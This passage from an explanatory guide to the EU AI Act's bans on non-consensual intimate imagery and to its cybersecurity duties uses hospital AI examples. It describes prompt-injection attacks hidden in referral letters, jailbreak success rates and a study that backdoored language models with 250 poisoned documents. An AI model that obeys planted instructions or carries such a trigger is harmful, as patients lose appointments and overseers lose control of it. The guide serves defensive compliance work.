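The ban on intimate imagery covers images, video, audio and similar material. The output must be realistic and must show a person's intimate parts or show the person in sexually explicit activity. Recital 12, part of the explanatory preamble, applies "realistic" to the person's face, voice or body and not to the scene, so a believable nude of a colleague would count even if the setting were obviously fake, such as the moon. Consent must be explicit and specific to the picture, so a colleague who posts a beach photograph has not consented to a nude made from it.

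| What the scar preview might return | Covered by the ban on intimate imagery? |
|---|---|
| A realistic nude of a colleague, made from a clothed photograph without her consent | Yes |
| A cartoonish nude of the same colleague | No |
| A patient's own chest after breast surgery, with her explicit consent | No |
| A simulation that doctors need to treat an unconscious patient | No, if it complies with medical and data protection law |
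| An existing intimate photograph with better contrast or a new background | No |
| The same photograph, altered without consent to expose more | Yes |

These exceptions apply only to the ban on intimate imagery. The only exception for child sexual abuse material is a "without right" defence under national law, which covers work such as a police investigation.

### Two ways for a provider to break the law

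Under both bans, a provider breaks the law by selling a system whose intended purpose is to generate the prohibited material, even if the system has safeguards. Advertising counts towards the intended purpose, so an app advertised as a way to see people undressed is prohibited even if its manual describes only acceptable uses.

Most products are less obvious. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* describes a range from apps that advertise their ability to sexualise real people to general-purpose software such as face-swapping apps. For the general-purpose end of that range, the Omnibus adds a test with several conditions. In short:

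**unlawful = made for the purpose, or (foreseeable and reproducible and without adequate safeguards)**

The conditions in brackets must all hold, so a provider with an honest purpose can avoid the ban by showing that the output was not reasonably foreseeable, that nobody can reproduce it without significant technical modification, or that the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Recital 12 is explicit that the ban should not prevent providers from building a model that is technically able to produce nudity, but they may not put such a system on the market or into service without dealing with the misuse.

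If the software company extended its preview to breast surgery, the assistant would produce intimate images by design, with the patient's consent. Recital 12 then calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. A ticked box marked "I have this person's permission" would prove very little, because the person ticking it may not be the person in the photograph. The hospital would have much better evidence if a nurse took the photograph during an appointment, after the patient had signed a form.

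### Foreseeable from what the system can do

Article 5 ties foreseeability to the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and user-facing functions, all of which an assessor can examine. For the scar preview, an assessor would check whether the image model was trained on nude pictures, whether the assistant accepts photographs of anybody, and whether users can type free instructions. If the company replaced the text box with a menu of five operations and accepted only close-ups of knees and elbows, it could argue fairly convincingly that nobody would use it to make a nude.

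The company has almost no chance of winning that argument when its product has a text box and accepts full-length photographs. Since Grok, every provider of a photo editor has had evidence that people already try this with similar products.

### How often is "reproducible"?

The regulation does not define "reproducible" or set a numerical threshold for it. A sensible reading is that another person can follow the same method and get the same kind of result. The word can't require an identical picture, since image generators usually start from random noise and produce something different every time. A single screenshot on social media would not be enough to show that a result is reproducible.

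This still leaves open how often the method has to work. Suppose an instruction gets past the scar preview's safeguards in 1% of attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. If each request returns four pictures, 300 attempts take 75 requests, which a determined person could make in an evening. A failure rate that seems small to the engineers can therefore let such a person get the result almost whenever he wants.

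The calculation probably overstates the system's safety, because real users learn from each refusal and change their wording. Locking an account after three refused requests would make the 1% flaw much harder to exploit without any change to the model, at least until the user opens more accounts.

An assessor could show that an outcome is reproducible by writing down the method, having several people follow it from new accounts on different days, and reporting how many attempts each needed. The provider needs more evidence than a single refused request to argue that it isn't reproducible. Even 300 failed attempts in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 1%, by the same arithmetic the hospital used for its pilot messages.

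Testers also have to avoid breaking the law. Under Recital 13, the ban on child sexual abuse material should not prevent legitimate red-teaming, but only where national law has a "without right" defence. A company needs legal advice before running such a test. The recital has no equivalent for intimate imagery of adults. To test for such imagery, testers can use photographs of colleagues who have explicitly agreed, or pictures of people who don't exist and so aren't identifiable.

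"Significant technical modification" is also undefined. Rewording a request or switching to another language is plainly not a technical modification, and retraining a downloaded model on thousands of new pictures probably is a significant one. A harder case is a user who downloads an open model and deletes one line of code that called a separate filter, which is a technical change but takes ten seconds. A cautious assessor would treat it as foreseeable circumvention until a regulator or court decides otherwise.

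### Safeguards without a pass mark

Most providers of general-purpose tools will have to rely on their safeguards. Article 5 requires "reasonable and adequate" measures that reliably prevent the prohibited output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and that correct observed or reported misuse. A provider therefore needs a way to receive complaints as well as an effective filter.

Recital 12 lists measures that a provider could use, though none is compulsory:

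- Before and during training, it can remove harmful pictures from the data and train the model to refuse.
- While people use the system, it can screen instructions, classify and filter the pictures, restrict certain uses and look for patterns of abuse.
- Afterwards, it can act on notices from victims and other users.

The recital also explains what makes measures "adequate". They should match the state of the art, and they should demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider will struggle to call its filter state of the art if competitors block far more requests, but matching competitors is not enough if every filter on the market is poor.

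The word "demonstrably" is the most useful one for an assessor because it means the provider needs test results, not just a description of the filter. But the regulation does not specify what share of attempts a safeguard must stop, how skilled the testers should be, or how quickly a provider must fix a reported flaw. The standard is also a little unclear, because "reliably prevent" in Article 5 is more demanding than "sufficiently reduce" in Recital 12. A recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it, so aiming for reliable prevention is safer.

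It is also unclear whether the size of the service matters. Suppose two services use the same filter, one edit in 1,000 is an attempt at a fake nude, and the filter misses 1% of those attempts. A hospital that makes 20 scar previews a day would get about seven attempts a year and produce one prohibited picture every 14 years or so. A social network with ten million edits a day would produce 100 prohibited pictures a day. Recital 12 refers to reducing the likelihood "in each specific case". If a case is a single request, the filter is adequate for both services or for neither. If it is a whole system, the social network presumably needs a much better filter. The wording allows either reading, though the second makes more sense for safety.

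Until regulators settle these points, the provider has to set its own acceptance criterion and be ready to defend it. For the scar preview, the company might require that testers who know how the filter works produce no prohibited picture in 600 attempts. That result would show, at the usual 95% confidence, that those testers' methods succeed at most about 0.5% of the time. The company might also promise to block any reported method within two days and then repeat the test with close variants of it. The 600 attempts and the two-day limit are invented figures, but an authority could at least check whether the company chose its figures before testing and kept to them.

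Correcting a model is harder once the provider has released it for anyone to download, because the provider can't recall the copies. Recital 12 makes some allowance for this, since corrective measures are judged in light of how the provider released the system, including as open source. In practice, such a provider has to do most of its work before release, above all on the training data.

### The deployer's separate test

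A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system intending to generate the prohibited material, whether the system was designed for this or the deployer had to get around its safeguards. Accidental output is not an offence, and neither is lawful use of a system that lacks the safeguards it should have had.

If the software company never put a filter on the scar preview, this ban prohibits the company from selling it but does not stop the hospital from continuing to use it for scars. The hospital still has good reason to ask for the company's test results before buying, since its patients and staff could be the victims.

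The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A man who makes a fake nude of his neighbour at home is therefore outside this ban, although he may be committing a crime under other laws. This makes the provider's safeguards more important. On the day the ban took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, made a similar case for acting early. She argued that removing the pictures after the harm has happened is nowhere near enough, according to the Romanian news article *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*.

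### Fines and the first day of enforcement

According to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, the maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million. The Omnibus gave "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger than small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two ceilings for other breaches of the Act, but not for breaches of Article 5.

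National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. The AI Office is generally solely responsible when one company or group develops both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. A case about Grok inside X would probably go to the AI Office. The triage assistant runs on another company's model, so a national authority would handle it. Before the Omnibus became law, one national communications regulator told Tech Policy Press that the practical arrangements were "not yet fully defined at the EU level".

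On 2 December the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudification apps on their services, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. The Commission asked what the companies were doing to stop such apps from spreading and to keep users, including minors, from downloading them. The requests fall under the Digital Services Act, so they concern how the apps reach the public, not whether any provider's safeguards are adequate. They don't establish a breach, as tv3.lt's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes* notes, though the answers could lead to an investigation.

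The Commission published draft guidelines on the two bans the same day and will take comments until 8 January 2027. Providers therefore had to comply before the guidelines were final.

### Was the ban rushed?

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights organisations, had warned in June that the ban was "rushed" and made through the wrong process. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International, Access Now and others, notes that Article 112 of the AI Act already provides for a yearly review of the banned practices. Lawmakers instead added the new bans to a bill that was supposed to simplify the Act. EDRi argued that they skipped proper consultation, particularly with the communities affected, and that including a popular ban made a package that weakened other protections look better than it was.

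Legislators justified the ban as urgent. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the bill through Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that people perceived a gap in the law and saw the Omnibus as an opportunity to fill it. Recital 11 refers to an "urgent need" for an explicit prohibition. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, which reports the final vote, McNamara says that nudification apps affect "real people, overwhelmingly women". Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Both this vote and the earlier one covered the whole package, including the delays for high-risk systems, so neither count measures support for the ban alone.

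Both sides have a point. Waiting for the yearly review could have left the gap open for longer when the apps were already in wide use. But the haste also caused problems, probably including the undefined terms. AlgorithmWatch signed EDRi's paper although it had called for a ban on AI that people can use to make sexual deepfakes, so the dispute is more about how lawmakers drafted and passed the measure than about whether to act.

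EDRi also objects to the substance of the ban, arguing that a provider should not be liable simply because somebody can jailbreak a general-purpose system, and that a broad ban will encourage companies to block lawful material, such as information on sexual health. The wording of Article 5 largely addresses the concern about liability. One successful jailbreak does not make a provider liable, because the outcome must also be foreseeable and reproducible, and the safeguards inadequate. EDRi acknowledges these distinctions but remains cautious about them.

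The worry about excessive blocking is harder to dismiss. A provider that faces a fine of €35 million and has no pass mark will tend to block too much. The software company could protect itself by making the scar preview reject every photograph of a torso, but that would turn away patients preparing for heart or hernia surgery. An assessor should therefore count both the legitimate requests the filter refuses and the prohibited pictures it lets through.

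## Describing the attackers and what they can reach

Once the hospital has listed the unintended uses, it can assess whether the triage assistant is protected against hacking, which is the other criterion. Someone must first describe the attacker, because how well a filter on referral letters works depends on the attacker's skill and time, just as the lock on a medicine cabinet protects well against a visitor but hardly at all against a locksmith with an hour to spare.

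### Five facts about an attacker

A usable description of an attacker gives their goal, knowledge, access, resources and number of attempts. If any of these is missing, two honest testers can reach opposite results on the same system.

An attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. The person who sells appointments wants slots in the calendar, while an extortion gang wants to obtain patient records or bring a hospital to a standstill. A flaw that leaks the names of 50 patients is therefore very valuable to the gang but useless to the seller.

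Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about a model. White-box attackers know everything about it, including its parameters. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and see outputs, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Relying on attackers' ignorance is risky. Since the nineteenth century, cipher designers have assumed that the enemy knows how the cipher works and lacks only the key. Similarly, if the software company built its assistant on a model that anyone can download, attackers can study that model on their own computers for as long as they like.

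An attacker can reach an assistant without ever logging in. For example, a private clinic that wants its patients seen first could hide a line in its referral letter template telling the assistant to rate the case as urgent. Patients would then unknowingly deliver the attack when they submit their letters.

An attacker's resources and number of attempts belong together in the description, because a defender can often make more attempts require more resources, as with locking accounts on the scar preview. If an attacker needs about 100 letters to get one hidden instruction through, and each account can send three a day, he needs 34 accounts for one day or one account for 34 days. But the limit doesn't stop someone who rehearses on his own copy of the model and sends only the letter that works.

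The description should also name the attackers the hospital has decided not to plan for and explain why. The hospital can reasonably leave out a foreign intelligence service because it has no use for a booking calendar, but should not leave out dismissed employees because the IT department finds them awkward to discuss.

### What Article 15(5) requires

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The technical solutions for cybersecurity must suit the circumstances and the risks. To address AI-specific vulnerabilities, they must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

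The paragraph contains no number, and a provider has to decide who might attack before it can judge what is appropriate. The paragraph doesn't name prompt injection, but the general duty covers it, since a letter that makes the assistant cancel appointments alters the system's use.

"Unauthorised third parties" is harder to apply. It is better to judge authorisation separately for each action, because otherwise one could argue that nothing a patient with a valid account types to the assistant is an attack. The hospital has authorised him to describe his symptoms and book a visit for himself, but not to move anybody else's visit.

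According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's listed areas of use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Both dates are fixed, even if the supporting standards are not ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A private hospital that buys early may therefore own an assistant that Article 15 never covers, and would have to write the same requirements into its contract.

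### The draft standard prEN 18282

The European standards bodies have drafted a method for meeting Article 15(5) in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), known as prEN 18282. The public enquiry opened in May 2026 and ended in Germany on 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. The European Parliament's research service still listed the standard as unfinished on 21 October 2026.

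After publication, the standard will gain special legal weight only if the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The European Commission explains that an annex to each such standard maps those requirements to its clauses. So far only the standard on quality management has been cited, on 14 October 2026, as Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports. In November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). People outside the committees have an obvious interest in reading the text, since it may in practice settle what counts as secure.

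Any assessor can follow the order of the draft's clauses. The provider starts with the circumstances, the specific, short-term conditions that enable or shape a risk. The long-term setting, such as the hospital's network, is the "environment". At the hospital, one circumstance would be a holiday weekend, which an attacker who knows the rota will choose because a single nurse is then reviewing the messages that four nurses handle on a Tuesday.

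The description then covers the assets, meaning whatever needs protection. The draft lists AI-specific assets in their own binding annex, while its examples of threats, vulnerabilities and measures are in an annex that is only guidance. The assistant's assets include its hidden instructions, the patients' letters, and its permission to change the calendar, which people easily overlook because it isn't listed as a purchase.

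A vulnerability is a weakness in an asset, and a threat is something that could exploit it. A language model takes in instructions and information as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart, which is a vulnerability. The clinic with the doctored template is a threat. The draft links vulnerabilities, threats and measures to one another, so an assessor can look for vulnerabilities with no matching measure.

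The provider then works out the risks by combining the probability of an incident with the size of the loss. One note in CEN-CENELEC's draft describes cybersecurity risk as potential harm to an organisation. IT departments usually think of risk this way, but the description is too narrow for a hospital. If 40 cardiology patients lose their appointments, the disruption to the hospital may be minor, but one of them may have a heart attack while waiting for a new date. The AI Act's own definition of risk, which the draft also includes, does not restrict whose harm counts.

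### Prevent, detect, respond, resolve, control

Measures come last, and the draft sorts them by the same five verbs as Article 15(5). For an instruction hidden in a referral letter, the hospital and the software company could divide them like this:

- To prevent the attack, the company strips out any text that a human reader couldn't see.
- To detect it, the system raises an alarm when a letter leads to a booking that the patient's own message never asked for.
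- To respond, the system holds the booking and passes the letter to a nurse.
- To resolve it, staff restore the lost appointments from the calendar's history, and the company repairs the filter.
- To control the damage over time, the company limits each letter to one change in the calendar, so that the next trick nobody foresaw costs one appointment and not 40.

If the filter misses one letter in 20, the alarm misses one in ten, and the two fail independently, both should miss only one in 200. But if both rely on the same language model, wording that fools the filter will probably fool the alarm as well, and both could miss close to one in 20. The limit on changes doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so it is the layer to trust most.

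The draft lets a provider use another measure where a recommended technique is not reasonably attainable, if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. Those justifications are a good place for an assessor short of time to start, because they show where the provider found the recommended defence too difficult.

The draft seems to give the least detail on the threats that matter most to a hospital using a product like the triage assistant. Its table of contents gives each of the five attack classes in Article 15(5) a separate heading for each of the five verbs, but "Threats related to generative AI models" gets only one heading and about a page. The definitions distinguish direct prompt injection, which an attacker types in, from indirect prompt injection, which arrives inside a document. The draft also has headings for what testers should assume the attacker knows and for acceptance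 criteria. But the hospital will still have to work out much of its defence against hidden instructions without detailed help from the standard.

### What each attack takes

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text or pictures. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which the attacker enters. Its categories mostly match the European ones, under slightly different names.

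| Attack | What the attacker works on | What the victim loses | Where NIST puts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | One input to a finished model | A correct result for that input | Evasion |
| Poisoning | Training data, retrieved data or pre-trained parts | Normal behaviour, sometimes only when a trigger appears | Poisoning; for generative AI, mainly supply chain attacks |
| Confidentiality attack | The model's answers to many queries | Training records, parameters or hidden instructions | Privacy attacks; for generative AI, partly under prompting |
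| Prompt injection | Instructions that the model reads | Control over what the system does | Direct prompting and indirect prompt injection |
| Compromise of a supplier | Software, data or models from outside | Whatever the component can reach | Supply chain attacks |

Evasion differs from lying in that it exploits a quirk of the model, whereas the patient who invents chest pain gives false information that would also mislead a nurse. If adding "as discussed with the ward" to any complaint made the model rate it as more urgent, the person selling appointments would put the phrase in every message, even though it would not sway a nurse.

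Membership inference is a confidentiality attack, less familiar than model inversion or parameter theft, in which the attacker finds out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a company trained its model only on patients of an HIV clinic, learning that someone's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

Direct and indirect prompt injection need different defences because the attacker's instruction reaches the system by a different route. For example, a hospital can close the account of an attacker who types the instruction himself. But if the instruction arrives in a clinic's template, the account belongs to an innocent patient, and closing it punishes her without stopping the clinic.

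Suppliers matter because very little of a modern AI product is made by the company that sells it. An AI assistant might use one firm's language model, another firm's program for reading PDF files and a dozen free software libraries. Some file formats for AI models can run code when someone opens the file, so an attacker who tampers with a download could take over a server as soon as the file is opened there.

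Article 15(5) lists "model flaws" alongside attacks, although a flaw is a weakness rather than something an attacker does. In practice, this means a provider must also deal with mistakes nobody planted if an attacker could find and use them.

NIST lists one attacker goal for generative AI that Article 15(5) doesn't spell out, which is enabling misuse. This includes jailbreaks such as the question about the undetectable sedative.

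### How many documents it takes to poison a model

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attacker must control a certain share of the training data to poison a model, as many researchers used to assume. If so, larger models would be safer, because they train on more data and the same share would mean more documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) was a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

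They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text suited to its size, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into that text. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary writing, then a made-up trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor, which would make a model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared but behave normally otherwise. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice as much clean text. They ran every set-up three times, training 72 models in all.

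The researchers tested the backdoor by giving the trained models 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and comparing how predictable the continuations were. The backdoor was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

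This should change how an assessor reads a supplier's figures. Suppose the developer of the assistant's language model reports that it screened 99.9% of its training text. If it trained on 260 billion tokens, the unscreened 0.1% is 260 million tokens, enough to hold the same attack about 600 times. Reporting a percentage made sense when people thought an attacker needed to control a percentage of the training data. The hospital now needs to know whether a stranger could get a few hundred documents into the data, and for any model trained on the open web the answer is probably yes.

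There are good reasons not to be alarmed. The study does not show that planting 250 documents in a model's original training data would be enough to make it leak records or drop its safeguards. The backdoor tested at that stage produced gibberish, which is among the mildest effects a backdoor can have. The researchers found a similar pattern, however, when they poisoned the later fine-tuning of existing models to make them comply with harmful requests. The largest model trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading systems, and nobody knows whether the number of documents needed stays the same for larger models. Developers also train their models further before release, which can weaken a backdoor. The attacker must still get the trigger in front of the hospital's assistant, though a referral letter containing it would be enough.

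The hospital can't find such a backdoor by trying phrases, because there are far too many. The cap on calendar changes that limits a hidden instruction can also limit what a backdoor could do.

### The server and the weights

Somebody who has the calendar administrator's password can cancel every appointment in the hospital without sending the assistant a message. CEN-CENELEC's draft, prEN 18282, leaves this kind of attack to conventional cybersecurity standards. That is reasonable, since those standards already exist, but a provider could follow the draft fully and still run the assistant on a server that nobody has updated for two years. ALTAI's examples leave a similar gap, but only in the draft is it explicit.

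For the hospital, ordinary security mostly means requiring a second login step for staff, installing updates promptly, keeping backups where an extortion gang can't reach them, and closing accounts on the day somebody leaves. These measures aren't specific to AI, but they will probably prevent more harm than any filter on the language model.

The model's weights, or parameters, also need protection. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters, account limits or logs, and can prepare white-box attacks on every product that uses it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, identified 38 ways to steal weights and proposed five security levels. They defined each level by the type of attacker it should probably stop.

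| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
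| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The scale describes the attackers that defenses against theft must stop, as the hospital must do for its own system. Ten hired experts with a million dollars could refute a developer's claim to meet SL3, whereas "our weights are secure" is unfalsifiable. The attacker's budget grows tenfold from SL3 to SL4 and a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5. RAND's researchers judged that developers at the time could not reach SL5 without years of work and help from governments.

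In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) covers the weights of the most capable models, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that signs it must set a security goal naming the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. It must then protect the weights accordingly, for example by recording where every copy is kept, restricting and logging access, encrypting the files and screening staff who could reach them. A draft of the Code set RAND's third level as the minimum, but the final text lets each developer define its own goal, which makes developers' promises harder to compare. The European Parliament notes that signing doesn't bring the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write such a standard for these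 models.

To check that their defences meet the goal, signatories are to use security reviews, red-teaming of networks and facilities and, where suitable, rewards for outsiders who report flaws. They are to bring in outside reviewers when their own staff lack the expertise. Auditors elsewhere in the software industry do related work by reading policies, interviewing staff, sampling access logs and watching whether people follow the rules. Buyers usually see the result as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which confirms that a company has a working system for managing security risks, or as a SOC 2 report, which is common among American firms. A type 1 SOC 2 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

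Neither document specifies which attackers the company can stop. Each also has a limited scope, which buyers seldom read. A certificate that covers the software company's offices in Lyon doesn't show whether the rented machines that run the assistant are secure, so the hospital should ask for the scope statement and the latest penetration test along with the certificate.

If the assistant uses a model that anyone can download, the worry is that someone has altered the weights, since there is no need to steal them. The software company can compare a digital fingerprint of its copy with the one the developer published. This takes a few minutes and catches any tampering that happened after the developer took the fingerprint, but not a backdoor that was already there.

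### A broader baseline from ETSI

Another European body, the telecommunications standards institute ETSI, has published EN 304 223, a baseline standard for AI security. It is based on a British government code of practice and sets out 13 principles covering a system from design to disposal. They include assessing threats, tracking assets, securing infrastructure and the supply chain, testing, monitoring behaviour, and deleting data and models properly when the system is retired.

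For the hospital, ETSI's standard has three advantages over prEN 18282. It covers the infrastructure as well as the model, it directly addresses the organisation that operates a system as well as the developer, and it applies whether or not the system is high-risk. But it is a baseline with less detail on each attack, and it was not written to give providers the AI Act's presumption of conformity. A sensible hospital would use ETSI's principles to check that it hasn't forgotten a whole area and prEN 18282 to examine the AI-specific part more closely, but it would still have to describe its own attackers.

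### The attackers of the triage assistant

Suppose the software company's security engineer and the hospital's head of IT spend a day on this. They start with the assets, writing down who would want each one and how that person would get at it.

| Asset | Attacker | Way in | Harm | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A stranger with a grudge | Hidden instruction in a referral letter | Patients lose appointments | One change per letter, confirmed by the patient affected |
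| Urgency rating | The person selling appointments | Wording that always scores as urgent | Sicker people wait longer | Nurse reviews urgent cases; alarm for repeated phrases |
| Hidden instructions | A curious user | Persistent questions in the chat | The user learns how the filters work | Keep passwords and private data out of them |
| Patients' messages | A clerk with a valid login | Bulk export of the logs | Private complaints become public | Restrict exports and log each one |
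| Records and servers | An extortion gang | Stolen staff password | Records leak and clinics close | Second login step, updates, separate backups |
| Records used in training | Someone looking for a named person | Many carefully chosen queries | A diagnosis becomes known | Provider leaves out identifiable records and tests for leaks |
| Language model | Someone who plants documents online | Training text from the web | Odd behaviour when a trigger appears | Provider documents its sources; limits on what the assistant can do |
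| PDF reader | A criminal who breaks into its maker | A tampered update | Control of the server | Check signatures; run the reader in isolation |

The hospital can fully test only the attacks in the first three rows by writing to its own assistant. The clerk and the gang are matters for its IT department. For the last three rows, the hospital depends largely on what the software company will show it, and the company depends on the model's developer and the maker of the PDF reader.

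If the assistant makes 60 calendar changes a day and a nurse needs 20 seconds to check each, the confirmation in the first row takes 20 minutes of nursing time a day. Texting the affected patient to confirm would take almost no staff time, and the patient has the best reason to read the message. Some patients will miss it, so the hospital needs a rule for when a patient doesn't reply. For a cancellation, the safer rule is to keep the appointment.

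The table is still too brief for a tester. The first row needs the five facts, which the hospital might write as follows. The attacker wants to change another patient's booking. He knows how the attachment filter works but can't see the software company's code. He can get letters into the system but has no staff login. He has a laptop, a week and a downloaded copy of a similar language model, and he can send 400 letters. Another hospital might reasonably give him a month. But if a hospital gave him only an afternoon and no knowledge of the filter, it would be testing its assistant against a much less capable attacker than the one it has reason to fear.

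## Measuring resistance to attacks

The hospital has described an attacker who hides instructions in referral letters and is limited to one week and 400 letters. Testers can now play this attacker and count how often they succeed. The same count can mean very different things depending on how the testers chose their attacks and what they treated as one attempt.

### Classifiers and the worst case within a bound

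Researchers first worked out how to measure resistance on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Suppose the software company adds one to the triage assistant that sorts patients' photographs of moles into "see a doctor soon" and "routine". Its ordinary accuracy is the share of test photographs it sorts correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still sorts correctly after an attacker has made the worst possible change to each photograph within a stated bound:

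**robust accuracy = share of photographs x for which f(x + δ) = y for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε**

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct category and ε is the bound on the size of the change. A common measure of that size is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a nurse will hardly notice the change if no value moves by more than 8.

Testers cannot try every change, because a small colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 values, each with up to 17 settings inside the bound. They search for a harmful change instead and count the photograph as safe if they find none, so a weak search produces a high score. Of 1,000 photographs, the classifier might sort 920 correctly when they are untouched and 610 after the testers' best attack. Its robust accuracy is then at most 61%, because a better attack could lower the figure.

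Certified robustness gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no change to the input within a radius r alters the classifier's answer, so that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r. If the company can prove this with a radius of 8 for 450 of the correctly sorted photographs, the true robust accuracy lies between 45% and 61%.

One widely used method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the classifier's most frequent answer. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer comes up with probability p above one half, the answer can't change within the radius

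**r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)**

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. This method measures a change by its overall length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 120,000 values. A radius of 1.16 lets an attacker switch one value fully from 0 to 1 but not two, since √2 is about 1.41. If he spreads the change evenly, he can move each value by less than one step in 255.

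The guarantee holds only inside its bound because the proof considers no other changes. A patient who photographs her mole under a yellow lamp changes almost every pixel by more than 8, and tilting the phone may do the same. The certificate covers neither change, though both are innocent. Researchers choose these bounds largely because they can prove results about them, and attackers have no reason to stay within them.

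Changes to text are even harder to bound. Adding the single word "not" to a referral letter reverses its meaning, while a hidden paragraph of 60 words may leave the letter looking the same to a nurse. Testers therefore mostly count successful attacks on language models and on agents, which are systems that use a language model to take actions.

### One attempt and many

An attacker usually needs only one success, so the attack success rate per attempt, p, matters less to him than his chance of getting at least one success in k attempts. The calculation for the scar preview, which assumed that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, has the general form

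**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

Real results often differ from what the formula gives. The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with prompt injections that The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes as "very strong". The injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

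The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much weaker than others. If an attack works half the time in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine, its average success rate is 5%. Ten attempts at each scenario will almost certainly break the weak one and none of the others, so the attacker succeeds in 10% of the scenarios, while the formula gives 40%. A hospital that sees only the average would not learn that it has one weak scenario to fix.

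The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success, because attackers learn from refusals. Testers should therefore make the k attempts and report the results, and use the formula only for a first estimate.

Testers also have to define what counts as an attempt. Researchers at Cisco tested 15 models for harmful answers, first with single prompts and then with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate for single prompts but the lowest in conversations, about 8%, so a buyer's choice of model would depend on which test they used.

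### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers send the triage assistant 300 letters with hidden instructions and none of them changes a booking. The hospital can apply the same rule as it did to its pilot messages: with no success in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.)

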